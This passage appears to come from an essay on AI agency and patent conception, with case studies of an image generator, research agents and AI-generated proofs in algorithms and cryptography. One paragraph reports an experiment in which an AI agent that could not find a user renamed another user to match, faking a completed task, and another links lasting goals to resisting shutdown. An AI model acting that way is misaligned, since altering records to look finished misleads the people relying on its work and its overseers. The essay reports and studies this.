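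**An image generator given one prompt.** The request for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve definite pictures, each of a different pitcher. Each could be complete as a picture, but the system hadn't settled on any of them and would probably draw others if asked again. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* points out that such a system's output is unpredictable but its action is perfectly predictable, since it always makes an image. Describing the generator as trying to match the prompt would predict its pictures far better than choosing colours at random. But if a faulty printer swapped green and red, a system whose goal was a green pitcher on paper would learn to draw a red one, whereas this generator would keep drawing green ones unless somebody retrained it. The finished generator therefore probably isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, though a newer system that inspects the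 printed page and corrects its drafts might be.

**A research agent given a broad question** decides which sources to trust, how to weigh conflicting findings and how to organize its report, while the user decides what the research is for. That fits autonomy in means. Whether the agent conceives anything depends on what it finds, since a report that only surveys possible treatments is no more a conception than Burroughs Wellcome's screening plan was. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared research ideas that AI systems drew from the literature with those behind human papers. The systems fully matched 24% of the checklist items about the broad research problem, but only 5% of those about the gap in existing work, with the same result for the motivation and for the method. They did much better when they were given the findings and only had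 to write the paper. When working from the literature, the systems seem to have found the goal without the solution, but a method that differs from the human one can be just as definite and may be better.

### An algorithm that GPT-6.2 Astra found

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, such as the cheapest set of cables that joins a group of towns. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) shows how to find one without random choices in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network. The problem had been open for decades, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* by Aaronson (2026), whose wife, Dana, had spent about two years on it. The best earlier method without random choices was very slightly slower, while a method that uses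 them had already reached linear time.

Aaronson quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. The comparison concerns only the conception test, because whether a patent can cover an abstract algorithm at all is a separate question.

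The model seems to have supplied a particular solution, not just the aim of finding a faster algorithm. Bosagh Zadeh (2026) explains in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* that the new proof limits the number of cost comparisons, and that an older result by Pettie and Ramachandran turns this limit into a running time. This reliance on earlier human work doesn't count against conception, because inventors may build on what others know.

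The solution was also definite enough for other people to use. Before the end of the month, Eriksson had shown that 944 comparisons per link are always enough, and Bosagh Zadeh had reduced this to 5.824, partly by adapting a component of the new algorithm. But both were working from the paper, which three specialists had already checked and simplified. A judge deciding whether the model's idea was complete would need to see its original output and know whether ordinary skill was enough to finish it. If the specialists filled a serious gap in the argument, that could have been a contribution to the conception.

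If the researchers' statement is accurate, their position resembles that of the NIH scientists who tested AZT, because they did expert work on an idea that wasn't theirs, in this case the model's. Under the strict AZT test, there may be no human who conceived the algorithm. But the researchers can now describe it in detail, which may be enough in practice under the USPTO's notice. A German court might accept them as inventors because they prompted the model. The Swiss judges would have to consider whether recognizing a good result was enough for people who, unlike Thaler, hadn't built the system.

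The evidence about goals is more limited. Reaching something so difficult is evidence of a goal, as with the blue balloon in Orseau and colleagues' grid. A program whose output didn't depend on the problem would be very unlikely to write a correct proof by chance, so something was probably steering toward the answer, at least during the work. This inference rests on a single success and doesn't show whether the model would have changed course for the right reasons if the task had changed.

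Better records could help with both the legal and the technical verdicts. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts argues that the disclosures mathematicians now write are "distributing credit, not a description of methods". Among other things, Huiberts wants papers to include the full transcripts, any hints the researchers gave, the steps the model left out, and the share of attempts that produced the key ideas. A judge would learn most from the transcripts, hints and missing steps, because they show who had which idea and how complete it was. The success rate would matter more to someone studying agency, because a model that finds the idea in nine sessions out of ten is much easier to describe as steering toward it than one that finds it once in a thousand.

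### Solutions without lasting goals, and goals without solutions

Nothing about the spanning tree result suggests that the model has a lasting goal involving spanning trees. It may have pursued the answer effectively during the task and had no tendency to return to the subject afterwards. Conception doesn't require a lasting goal, but whether a system has one matters a great deal for safety, because a system whose goals end with the task has less reason to resist being shut down afterwards.

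The opposite combination also occurs. Miehling and colleagues describe an experiment in a simulated workplace where an AI agent couldn't find a particular user, so it renamed another user to match. The agent seems to have been pursuing a goal, perhaps a completed task or a record that looked complete, and it chose an inventive method, but it didn't solve the problem it was given. Another example would be a system that screened a million compounds for an AIDS drug and found none. It might adapt after every failure and still produce nothing for a court to attribute to anyone.

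These cases seem to be exceptions. Difficult inventions seem almost always to come from systems pursuing goals, so an impressive invention is some evidence of agency. But the system that gets the credit may not be the goal-directed part. With NASA's paper-clip antenna, for example, much of the steering came from the people who set the requirements, not from the program that found the shape.

Two proofs from July 2026 show the same difficulty with a modern research agent. Both concern unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two usable copies. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra work on the problem for two hours at a time, and that he checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai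 ran the same model inside a system for proposing and criticizing solutions. They and Ragavan submitted their papers three hours apart, and both papers credit the model with the core ideas.

One would expect a model that steers toward a solution to reach the same result by two routes. But Ragavan corrected the model's course in one case and the special system helped correct it in the other, so some of the steering came from outside the model. Two successes are also weak evidence of reliability, because people rarely announce failed attempts. Ragavan's corrections matter for conception if they contained any of the core ideas, but even a correction with no ideas in it, such as an instruction to abandon a line of argument and start again, matters for agency.

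Researchers could learn more by rerunning the spanning tree task under different conditions. They would have to use a saved copy of the model without internet access, since later models may know the published answer. Huiberts makes a similar point about questions that nobody can investigate once a paper is public. The researchers could tell the model that a proof already exists and see whether it stops looking for one, or ask it to save memory instead of time and see whether its method changes. They could also interrupt it with unrelated work and leave the unfinished proof accessible. If it kept returning to the proof without being asked, across many trials, that would be evidence of a goal that outlasts its instructions, though it would not change who had conceived the algorithm.
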